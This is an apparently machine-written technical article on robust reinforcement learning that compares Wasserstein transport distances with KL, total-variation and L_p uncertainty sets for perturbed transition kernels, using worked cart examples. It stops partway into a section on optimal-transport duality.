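# Transport-based distances between nominal and perturbed transition kernels in robust reinforcement learning

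## Robust reinforcement learning and the cost of moving probability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act in an environment that responds to its actions. Much of the training happens in simulators, because trial and error on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. No simulator is exact, and small differences in friction, mass and motor response can make a controller that scored well in simulation fail on the real machine. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, which is usually called the reality gap.

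Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works in the worst environment within a set distance of the training environment. Which environment is worst depends on how one measures the distance. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the least cost, provides a family of distances that measure how far the next state of the environment has to move.

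### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and it receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The transition kernel $P$ gives the probability distribution of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on the current state.

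Rewards arrive over many steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 weighs them: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The value function is the expected discounted total from each starting state,

$$v^{\pi,P}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\Big],$$

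where the expectation runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ and $P$ produce together. It obeys a one-step consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The kernel enters twice, once in this step and once through the values of all later steps, which is why a small error in it can compound.

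The running example is a cart on a straight track, whose state is its position and velocity. The cart is at 10.00 m, moving at 1.00 m/s, and the agent's action accelerates it at 2 m/s². In one time step of 0.05 s, its position increases by 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.05 m and its velocity by 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s, so the next state is 10.05 m and 1.10 m/s. The simulator is deterministic, so its transition kernel puts probability 1 on that state. This is the nominal kernel, which the agent trains with, and any other kernel that might replace it is a perturbed kernel. For example, on a real track with a slight slope, the cart might arrive at 1.08 m/s.

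### A game against the transition kernel

Suppose the designer can name a set $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels, the uncertainty set, and is confident that the true one lies inside it. The robust problem is to find a policy whose return is highest when the kernel is the worst in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted total from the starting distribution. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents this as a zero-sum game. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary, often called "Nature", replies with the kernel that hurts it most. Nobody has to believe in a real opponent. The adversary is a device for computing a guarantee: whichever kernel in the set turns out to be true, the policy earns at least this much.

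For an arbitrary uncertainty set, the game is hard to solve. Grand-Clément shows, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof turns a routing problem into a robust evaluation problem. States are the vertices of a graph, the only reward is at the starting vertex, and the adversary tries to keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The adversary can reduce the return to a certain minimum exactly when the graph has a tour that visits every vertex once and ends where it began, so finding the worst kernel means finding the tour. The proof relies on the set tying the rows of the kernel together, so that the probability the adversary sends to a vertex from one state restricts what it can send there from others.

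A smaller example from the same notes shows how such ties affect the agent's decisions. One unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states, A and B, and only the first step counts. From A, the agent can get at most $1-p$. From B, it can choose a safe action that returns 0 or a bet that returns $2p-1$.

If the run starts in B, the adversary would set $p=0$ against any bet, so the agent should always play safe. If the run instead starts in A or B with equal chance, always playing safe guarantees only 0, because the adversary can set $p=1$, which makes A return 0 too. Betting half the time guarantees 0.25, because the bet pays off when A does badly. The right action in B therefore depends on where the run might have started, and no state-by-state calculation can find it.

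Rectangularity removes the tie by letting the adversary choose separately at each state-action pair, with a separate budget for each, so that $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. (A weaker version, s-rectangularity, separates the states but lets the choices for different actions in one state depend on each other.) In the example, the adversary can now set $p$ to 1 for A and to 0 for B, which lowers the agent's guarantee from 0.25 to 0.

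The rectangularity assumption causes that drop. A cart that is heavier than the simulated one is heavier everywhere on the track, but a rectangular adversary can make it heavy at 10.00 m and light again at 10.05 m. The guarantee still holds for every constant-mass cart in the set, but it may be much more pessimistic than necessary.

In exchange, the problem splits into one-step problems. The robust Bellman operator takes a guess $v$ at the value function and returns an improved guess:

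$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, v(s')\Big].$$

For each action, the inner minimum finds the next-state distribution $q$ with the lowest expected value. The outer maximum picks the action for which this worst-case value is highest. If two value estimates differ by at most $\delta$ at every state, their updates differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because neither the minimum nor the maximum can widen a gap and the discount shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single fixed point from any initial estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 updates cut the error below 1 per cent of its initial size.

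Grand-Clément proves that, for compact rectangular sets, the fixed point is the optimal robust value, and that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains it. His proofs cover finitely many states. For a cart with continuous position and velocity, the sum becomes an integral, and the same argument requires technical conditions on the kernel and the rewards.

The distance matters only through the inner minimum, where the shape of $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ determines which next states the adversary can reach and how much probability it can put on them.

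### Moving the state, falsifying it, or altering the action

"Adversary" has other meanings in this field, and two of them are easy to confuse with the one above. Schott and colleagues sort attacks by what they change: the agent's observation, its action, the current state, the transition, or the next state. The last three change which state the environment actually moves to, and these are the attacks that distances between transition kernels apply to.

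An adversary that falsifies observations does not change the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model it as a function that replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby false one before the agent sees it. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment transitions from the true one. For example, the sensor might show 10.07 m while the cart is at 10.05 m. If the policy would push equally hard at both positions, the attack has no effect. But if the cart really is at 10.07 m, the extra 0.02 m carries into every later step, whatever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend robust MDPs for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length.

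The mathematics also differs, because against the strongest adversary that falsifies observations, there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best from every state. In their three-state example, the adversary makes each state look like another. The policy that was optimal without an adversary then collects no reward, while a random policy still collects some.

The distinction between moving the state and altering the action is less clear. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two forms of action attack in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In the probabilistic form, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy form, the environment receives a weighted average of the two actions, with weight $1-\alpha$ on the agent's and $\alpha$ on the adversary's.

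Suppose the cart's motor can produce any acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s², $\alpha = 0.1$, and the adversary always brakes fully. Under the probabilistic form, the next velocity is 1.10 m/s with probability 0.9 and 0.90 m/s with probability 0.1. Under the noisy form, the acceleration is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 m/s², so the next velocity is always 1.08 m/s.

Either way the next state has changed, and Tessler and colleagues prove that their probabilistic form is a special case of a robust MDP whose uncertainty set mixes the nominal kernel and rewards with those that other policies would induce. But this set includes only transitions that the motor can produce. In this simulator the next position depends only on the velocity at the start of the step, so no action attack can shift it from 10.05 m in a single step. An adversary that changes the next state directly can put the cart at 10.04 m, as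 a gust or a bump in the track might, so it needs a separate limit on how far it can move the state.

### Couplings, ground costs and Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport supplies such a rule. If one probability distribution is a heap of sand and a second is the shape the heap should take, the work of reshaping the heap depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The definitions below follow the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026).

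A coupling $\Gamma$ of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a plan for the move. It lists how much probability $\Gamma(x,y)$ goes from each point $x$ to each point $y$. What leaves $x$ must add up to $\mu(x)$, and what arrives at $y$ must add up to $\nu(y)$. The plan may split the probability at one point among several destinations. A ground cost $c(x,y)$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $y$. The optimal-transport cost is the total price of the cheapest plan:

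$$\mathrm{OT}_c(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{x,y} c(x,y)\,\Gamma(x,y).$$

When the ground cost is a metric $d$ (an ordinary notion of distance between points) to the power $p$, the $p$-th root of this total is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\min_{\Gamma}\ \sum_{x,y} d(x,y)^p\,\Gamma(x,y)\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

Taking the root returns the result to the units of $d$. Other ground costs also give a usable transport cost, but Zhu and colleagues use the name Wasserstein only for this case.

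Here is one computed by hand. Give the cart's simulator some randomness and look at position alone, with $d(x,y)=|x-y|$ in metres. The nominal distribution puts probability 0.8 on 10.05 m and 0.2 on 10.10 m. The perturbed one puts 0.5 on 10.05 m, 0.3 on 10.10 m and 0.2 on 10.25 m. One possible plan is:

| From | To 10.05 m | To 10.10 m | To 10.25 m | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.05 m | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
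| 10.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total arriving | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Half the probability stays put. Moving a probability of 0.3 by 0.05 m adds 0.015 m to the average distance moved, and moving 0.2 by 0.15 m adds 0.030 m, for a total of 0.045 m. No plan can have a smaller average, because the mean position rises by 0.045 m between the two distributions and a plan cannot raise the mean by more than the average distance it moves probability. So $W_1 = 0.045$ m. A plan that sends probability from both starting points to the three destinations in the same proportions has a larger average distance of 0.055 m.

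The optimal plan need not be unique. One could leave the 0.2 at 10.10 m where it is, move 0.1 there from 10.05 m, and move 0.2 from 10.05 m to 10.25 m. That also gives a total of 0.045 m. Order 2 favors the plan in the table, because squaring makes one long move count for more than two shorter moves with the same total distance. The plan in the table gives 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.00525 m², against 0.00825 m² for the alternative, so $W_2$ is the square root of 0.00525 m², or about 0.072 m.

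An uncertainty set now takes one line. Around the nominal distribution $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ at each state-action pair, draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \big\{\, q : W_p\big(q, \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le \varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ limits how far the adversary can move the nominal distribution, and with this metric it is a length. When $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m, the perturbed distribution above lies inside the ball of order 1 but outside the ball of order 2, so the radius alone does not determine which perturbations are allowed.

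The robust Bellman operator requires the worst distribution in the ball, which can be found by hand in a case this small. Suppose a position of 10.05 m is worth 10, one of 10.10 m is worth 9, and one of 10.25 m, dangerously near the end of the track, is worth 2. The adversary can place probability only on these three positions, within an order-1 radius of 0.045 m. The expected value under the nominal distribution is 9.8.

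The adversary chooses the moves that lose the most value per metre of transport. Moving probability from 10.10 to 10.25 m reduces value by 7 units over 0.15 m, or about 47 per metre. The rate is 40 per metre from 10.05 to 10.25 m and only 20 from 10.05 to 10.10 m. The adversary therefore first moves all 0.2 of the probability at 10.10 m to 10.25 m, which uses 0.030 m of transport. It uses the remaining 0.015 m to move another 0.075 of probability from 10.05 to 10.25 m. The expected value falls by 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0, to 7.8. With an immediate reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this action scores 1 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 8.02 in the robust update, compared with 9.82 in the ordinary update. The perturbed distribution in the table requires the same amount of transport but lowers the expected value only to 8.1.

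The original cart has a single certain next state, so the transport plan is trivial. If all the probability moves from that point to another single point, the transport distance is the distance between the two points, however small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities and ignores the distance between states, is infinite in this case, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A shift from 10.05 to 10.07 m at unchanged velocity gives a transport distance of 0.02 m. If the velocity shifts too, the metric has to combine metres with metres per second, and the designer has to decide how to weight them.

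### Where the idea came from

Robust MDPs long predate their transport version. Grand-Clément traces them to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The two standard references, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, appeared in 2005, and Schott and colleagues credit both papers with the robust value iteration that rectangular sets make possible. The balls that Grand-Clément lists as typical in applications still use norms on the probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or related divergences.

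Wasserstein balls entered decision processes around 2017. Zhu and colleagues credit Yang, whose paper that year took a convex-optimisation approach to distributionally robust MDPs with the Wasserstein distance. In September 2017, Eckstein's *Extended Laplace Principle for Empirical Measures of a Markov Chain* placed the same order-1 ball around each row of a transition kernel. Eckstein studied Markov chains, which have no actions or agent, and used the ball to bound a chain's worst long-run behaviour when its kernel is uncertain. Yang then turned to stochastic control in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), which cites earlier work on Wasserstein balls in one-shot optimisation, where a decision is made once and no state carries over. By June 2026, this research had extended to policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps along the slope of its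 return, in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026).

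## Transport costs compared with divergences and norms on probabilities

Most work on robust MDPs still uses divergences or norms on probabilities, which ignore the distance between states. When the simulator is deterministic, as is common in robotics, the resulting uncertainty sets can either prevent the adversary from changing the next state at all or allow it to choose a very distant one, such as moving a cart to the far end of its track in one step.

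### Comparing probabilities state by state

Let $\hat p$ be the nominal distribution of the next state at one state-action pair, and $q$ a perturbed one. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, work with total variation and name three alternatives: the chi-squared divergence, $L_p$ norms and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The standard definitions are

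$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{x} q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{\hat p(x)},\qquad \chi^2(q\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{x}\frac{(q(x)-\hat p(x))^2}{\hat p(x)},$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,\hat p)=\tfrac12\sum_{x}|q(x)-\hat p(x)|,\qquad \|q-\hat p\|_p=\Big(\sum_{x}|q(x)-\hat p(x)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, under $q$, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence sums the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability, so the same change counts for more at a state with low nominal probability. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move, between 0 and 1. The $L_1$ norm is twice the total variation, and $L_p$ norms with higher $p$ give more weight to the largest single change.

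The KL and chi-squared divergences both have $\hat p(x)$ in a denominator, so they are infinite if $q$ puts any probability on a state where $\hat p$ has none. A KL or chi-squared ball of finite radius therefore contains only distributions on the support of $\hat p$, the set of states with positive nominal probability. An adversary restricted to such a ball can make possible next states more likely but cannot add new ones.

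In the noisy cart example, the nominal distribution puts probability 0.8 at 10.05 m and 0.2 at 10.10 m. The perturbed distribution puts 0.5 and 0.3 at those positions and the remaining 0.2 at 10.25 m. Both divergences are infinite because 10.25 m lies outside the nominal support. The total variation is 0.3, the $L_1$ distance is 0.6, the $L_2$ distance is about 0.37, and the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.045 m. Moving the remaining 0.2 from 10.25 m to 10.11 m reduces the Wasserstein distance to 0.017 m, while moving it to 20 m increases the distance to about 2 m. The divergences, total variation, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances are the same in all three cases.

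### Norms on probabilities and norms on states

The word "norm" is confusing here because it can apply to two different objects. An $L_p$ uncertainty set uses the norm of the difference between two probability vectors, while a Wasserstein distance often uses the norm of the difference between two states as its ground cost.

Suppose the nominal next state has position 10.05 m and velocity 1.10 m/s, the perturbed one has position 10.08 m and velocity 1.14 m/s, and the designer weights 1 m and 1 m/s equally. As a ground cost, the $L_2$ norm of the displacement is 0.05 and the $L_1$ norm is 0.07. If the two certain outcomes are instead written as probability vectors, each with a single 1, their $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, and their $L_1$ distance is 2. These values are the same for any two distinct states. "An $L_2$ ball of radius 0.05" could therefore mean a small disc of next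 states or a limit on changes in probability. The $p$ in $L_p$ is also ambiguous because the same letter denotes the order of a Wasserstein distance, which can be chosen separately from the norm. For example, a Wasserstein distance of order 1 can use an $L_2$ ground cost.

For $p$ above 1, an $L_p$ norm on probability vectors also depends on how finely the designer divides the track. Moving a probability $m$ from one cell to one other cell gives an $L_2$ distance of $1.41m$. If the designer divides the destination into many small cells and the same probability is spread evenly over them, the $L_2$ distance falls towards $m$. The adversary can then move up to 41 per cent more probability within the same radius, although the cart is unchanged.

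### A next state without noise

The simulator in the earlier example puts probability 1 on a single next state. We assume that this state is worth 100, that value falls by 10 per metre in one direction, and that the worst state, worth 0, lies 10 m away. Each adversary has a radius of 0.05.

When the nominal kernel is deterministic, a KL or chi-squared ball around it contains only that kernel, because any other distribution puts mass outside its one-point support. The worst-case value therefore equals the nominal value at every finite radius. Wang and Blanchet (2026) use this fact about KL balls in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*. In their deterministic example, the robust Bellman operator for a KL ball is the same as the ordinary one, and only a Wasserstein ball changes the regularity of the value function.

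In a total-variation ball, the adversary can move 5 per cent of the probability to any state. It chooses the worst state, which reduces the expected value by 0.05 × 100 = 5.

A Wasserstein ball of order 1 with a radius of 0.05 m limits the average distance the adversary can move probability to 0.05 m. The adversary can move all the probability by 0.05 m, or 0.5 per cent of it by the full 10 m. At 10 per metre, the loss in both cases is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

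The radii have different units, so 5 against 0.5 does not rank the two distances by severity. A Wasserstein radius of 0.5 m would also produce a loss of 5. What separates them is how the loss grows when the worst state is farther away and value keeps falling at the same rate:

| Distance to the worst state | KL, radius 0.05 | Total variation, radius 0.05 | Wasserstein, radius 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|
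| 1 m | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 m | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |

Under total variation, the worst state, which is also the farthest, determines the loss, even if no cart could reach it in a twentieth of a second. The loss is therefore sensitive to how the designer bounds the state space.

However, a Wasserstein ball can also allow a larger loss than a total-variation ball. If the cart is 0.04 m from an edge beyond which every state has value 0, the Wasserstein adversary can move all the probability over the edge and reduce the expected value from 100 to 0, while the total-variation adversary can still reduce it by only 5.

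### How noise sets the reach of a KL ball

Few real systems are free of noise. With Gaussian noise, unlike in the point-mass case, the KL ball contains other kernels, but the noise determines how far they can lie from the nominal one.

Let the nominal next position have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and shift the mean by $\delta$ without changing the spread. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at position $x$ is $\big(\delta(x-m)-\delta^2/2\big)/\sigma^2$. Under the shifted distribution $x-m$ averages $\delta$, so the divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Setting it equal to the radius $\rho$ gives the largest shift,

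$$\delta = \sigma\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

No other distribution in the ball, Gaussian or not, has a mean farther from $m$. With $\rho = 0.02$ the reach is $0.2\sigma$, which is 20 cm if the noise is 1 m, 2 mm if it is 1 cm, and zero if there is no noise. Covering a 5 cm shift takes a KL radius of 12.5 if the noise is 1 cm and 1,250 if it is 1 mm. The Wasserstein distance of that shift is 5 cm whatever the noise. The chi-squared reach also scales with $\sigma$ and equals $\sigma\sqrt{\log(1+c)}$ at radius $c$.

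In more than one dimension, how far a KL adversary can shift the next state depends on the direction. Suppose motor noise gives the cart's next velocity a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, while the next position follows exactly from the current velocity. With $\rho=0.02$, the adversary can shift the mean velocity by 0.002 m/s but cannot shift the position, so a bump that leaves the cart at 10.04 m lies outside every KL ball.

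This scaling has a statistical rationale. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation, so a small ball contains the kernels that are hard to tell from the nominal one using data. At $\rho = 0.02$, the expected log-likelihood ratio reaches 1 after about 50 observed transitions. If the nominal kernel is estimated from noisy records, these are the alternatives a cautious designer should worry about. If it is a physics engine with the wrong friction coefficient, a single noiseless transition refutes it, and the KL divergence is infinite whether the error is 1 mm or 1 m.

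### Total variation as a transport cost

Total variation is also the optimal transport cost when the ground cost is 1 for any move, however short, and 0 for staying put. The cost of a plan is then the amount of probability it moves. At each state, a plan can leave in place at most the smaller of $\hat p(x)$ and $q(x)$, so it must move at least $1-\sum_x\min(\hat p(x),q(x))$. This bound equals the total variation, and a plan that leaves exactly the smaller amount in place at every state attains it.

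For the noisy cart, the smaller amounts are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7, so 0.3 has to move. The two plans from the first section tied at 0.045 m, but they move different amounts of probability. The plan in the table moves 0.5, because it empties 10.10 m and refills it from 10.05 m, while the alternative moves only 0.3.

So total variation differs from the order-1 Wasserstein distance only in its ground cost. If $D$ is the largest distance between two states and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance between two different ones, any move costs between $d_{\min}$ and $D$ metres. Multiplying by the probability moved, and taking the cheapest plan on each side, gives

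$$d_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV}(q,\hat p)\ \le\ W_1(q,\hat p)\ \le\ D\,\mathrm{TV}(q,\hat p).$$

For the three positions 10.05, 10.10 and 10.25 m, the inequalities become 0.015 ≤ 0.045 ≤ 0.06. The right-hand inequality means that every total-variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside a Wasserstein ball of radius $D\varepsilon$. On a 10 m track, a total-variation radius of 0.05 gives a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 m, the radius at which the two losses above are equal.

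The left-hand inequality is trivial in continuous space, where different states can be arbitrarily close, so $d_{\min}$ is 0. For example, shifting a deterministic next state by a millimetre gives a tiny Wasserstein distance but a total variation of 1, the maximum.

A similar one-way relation holds for KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so on a space of diameter $D$, a KL ball of radius $\rho$ lies inside a Wasserstein ball of radius $D\sqrt{\rho/2}$. In continuous space, the reverse containment never holds, because every Wasserstein ball of positive radius includes distributions at infinite KL divergence from its center.

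### What speaks for divergences and $L_p$ sets

Given all this, why do so many methods still use these sets? One reason is computation. For a KL ball, the worst expected value has a formula with one unknown number, $\eta$, and expectations under the nominal kernel only. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, write it as

$$\min_{q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[v]=\sup_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta v}\big]-\frac{\rho}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

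The worst distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball is obtained by multiplying each nominal probability by $e^{-\eta v(x)}$ and rescaling, where $v(x)$ is the value of next state $x$. This shifts probability smoothly towards low-value states. A designer can estimate everything in the formula by sampling next states from the simulator. The problem for a Wasserstein ball also reduces to finding one unknown number, but its formula requires a search over nearby states for each sample.

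Kim and Sreenath expand the first term in powers of $\eta$ and find that the leading correction to the mean is $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}$ times the variance of the next state's value. For small radii, optimising over $\eta$ then gives a loss of about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of that value. This loss matches the Gaussian result and is 0 when the next state is certain.

For the noisy cart, with values of 10 and 9 at its two possible positions, the standard deviation is 0.4, and a radius of $\rho=0.02$ lowers the expected value by about 0.08. The loss cannot exceed 0.8 at any radius, because the dangerous position at 10.25 m, worth 2, cannot receive any probability. A loss of 0.8 requires putting all the probability on 10.10 m, at a divergence of $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. Kim and Sreenath similarly note that the shortcut of taking the minimum over $m$ sampled next states requires a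 radius of at least $\log m$. They also prefer KL to chi-squared, whose worst-case weights are cut off at zero and so do not vary smoothly.

Total variation also has a one-number formula. The adversary moves probability $\varepsilon$ from the best outcomes to the worst state. In Chi and colleagues' version, the minimum is taken over all states, including those with zero probability under the nominal kernel.

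For $L_p$ balls, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds on a known closed form in which the one-step loss is the radius times a generalised standard deviation of the value function. This deviation is computed over all states in the model, regardless of the agent's current state. The worst kernel subtracts the same pattern of probabilities at every state-action pair, scaled by the local radius, so the adversary always moves probability from the same high-value states to the same low-value ones.

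When all the radii are equal, the adversary lowers the score of every action by the same amount, so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy.

The closed form also assumes a radius small enough that every vector in the ball is a probability distribution. A deterministic kernel violates this at any positive radius, because it gives most states probability 0 and the ball allows those entries to turn negative. If the track is extended so that a state 10 m in the other direction is worth 200, then at an $L_1$ radius of 0.1 the formula subtracts 0.05 of probability from that state, which had none, and gives a loss of 10. The largest loss over valid distributions is 5.

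The simple form lets Kumar and colleagues handle uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. They place a single $L_p$ budget on the whole kernel, so that a large change at one state leaves less for the others, and split the resulting set into infinitely many rectangular ones. They argue that the known hardness proof does not apply, because it requires many separate linear constraints and a norm ball has only one constraint.

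The other advantage is statistical theory. Suppose a model has $S$ states and $A$ actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer can draw next states from the nominal kernel at any state-action pair. To find a policy within $\tau$ of the best robust value under total variation with radius $\varepsilon$, the number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\ \varepsilon\}\,\tau^2}.$$

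Chi and colleagues report a matching lower bound. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, ordinary reinforcement learning needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\tau^2)$ samples. The robust problem never needs more, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ it needs about a tenth as many.

A total-variation adversary with radius 0.1 can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, wherever the agent is, so the advantage of being in a good state fades quickly. By the Bellman equation, the gap between the best and worst robust values is at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, which is about 9 for $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 100 without an adversary. This smaller range makes the values easier to estimate, but it also leaves the agent little reason to plan far ahead.

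The result also does not extend to all divergences. Chi and colleagues warn that the robust problem can be much harder than the ordinary one for chi-squared sets of some radii, and that tight results for broad families of sets are still missing. The bound also grows with the number of states, so it is of little use for a cart with continuous position and velocity.

### Deep methods and nearly deterministic simulators

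Recent methods with neural networks use KL balls in continuous control, where the simulators are often close to deterministic. These methods need some source of randomness in the next state, because otherwise the adversary has no alternative outcomes to reweight.

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL adversary to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for some randomness in its actions. The agent learns from a fixed data set, and in continuous spaces the same state-action pair almost never occurs twice in it. One recorded next state per pair is not enough to estimate the KL formula, which takes the logarithm of an expectation. The total-variation formula avoids this difficulty because it is linear in the nominal kernel. To generate more next states for the KL formula, *DR-SAC* trains a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random noise into plausible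 next states. A second network predicts the unknown number in the formula for every state and action, which cut training on a pendulum task from 260 minutes to under 5.

The autoencoder also adds spread to the predicted next state. The simulated pendulum's equations of motion contain no noise, so a KL ball around the exact nominal kernel would contain only that kernel. With the autoencoder, the adversary can reweight a range of next states. How far it can shift the distribution then depends on the network's modelling error, which need not resemble the difference between the simulator and a real pendulum. The paper's regret bound assumes that the learned and true nominal kernels have the same support, which cannot hold when the pendulum is noiseless and the model's predictions are spread out.

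The method still did well in tests. On a lunar lander with engine power reduced by 30 per cent, it earned 9.8 times the average reward of plain soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the gain was about 6 per cent. Cui and colleagues searched for the radius that gave the best robustness on each task, which favours their method over baselines without such a setting.

They also compared it with Robust Fitted Q-Iteration, an earlier method based on total variation, and gave both methods the same numerical radius, which was 0.75 on the cart-pole task. At that radius, a total-variation adversary can move three quarters of the probability to the worst state at each step, while a KL adversary cannot change a transition whose next state is certain. The comparison therefore shows little about which distance is better.

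Kim and Sreenath note that one cannot sample from the reweighted distribution in a deterministic simulator, so they replace the single simulator with an ensemble of deterministic ones that differ in physical parameters such as mass and friction. At a given state and action, each member produces its own next state, and these next states form the support. A network predicts $\eta$ for each state and action. Training also draws more often on the simulators in which the current policy does badly, within a second KL budget.

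For the cart, five simulators with accelerations from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s² would give next velocities from 1.09 to 1.11 m/s, all at 10.05 m. The adversary can give more probability to 1.09 m/s, and at a radius of $\log 5$, or 1.61, it could put all the probability there. It cannot produce the 1.08 m/s of the sloping track. Kim and Sreenath write that their robustness extends beyond the sampled simulators, which is true in that the adversary can mix them and change the mixture from step to step. However, every next state still has to come from one of the sampled simulators.

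The experiments varied one parameter of a simulated walking robot at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, after training on 0.8 to 1.2 times that value. Outside the training range, the paper's method kept higher returns than ordinary training, uniform random variation of the simulator and two earlier robust methods. In a harder task, a quadrotor carried a load on a cable, with the load and cable twice the largest training values. Its average tracking error was 9.4 cm with the paper's method, against 13.9 cm with the next best. It never crashed with the paper's method, but crashed in 12 to 40 per cent of episodes with the others. The paper reports 20 episodes, but 12 per cent of 20 is not a whole number, so the true count is unclear.

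Using 4 simulators in the ensemble instead of 16 also lowered the normalised return on Ant, a four-legged robot, from 0.62 to 0.50. The results support reweighting an ensemble over sampling it uniformly, but they do not show how a transport adversary would have done on the same tasks, because none of the baselines used a Wasserstein ball.

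## From a perturbed distribution to a perturbed next state

The noisy cart had only three possible positions, so ranking the moves by value lost per metre was enough to find the worst distribution. A cart with continuous position and velocity has infinitely many possible moves, which can't be listed and ranked in this way. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search for one number and, for each nominal next state, a destination.

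### One price for every move

Let $b$ be the adversary's budget for the optimal-transport cost. For a Wasserstein ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the budget is $b=\varepsilon^p$, because the Wasserstein distance takes a $p$-th root at the end. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a strong duality theorem, which for a value function $v$ reads

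$$\inf_{q:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat p,q)\le b}\mathbb{E}_q[v]\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\Big[\inf_{y}\big\{v(y)+\lambda\,c(x,y)\big\}\Big]-\lambda b\Big\}.$$

The adversary chooses a whole distribution $q$ on the left side, while the right side uses only the nominal distribution $\hat p$. There, for each nominal next state $x$, the adversary looks for the destination $y$ with the lowest sum of value and transport cost, where the multiplier $\lambda$ converts cost into units of value.

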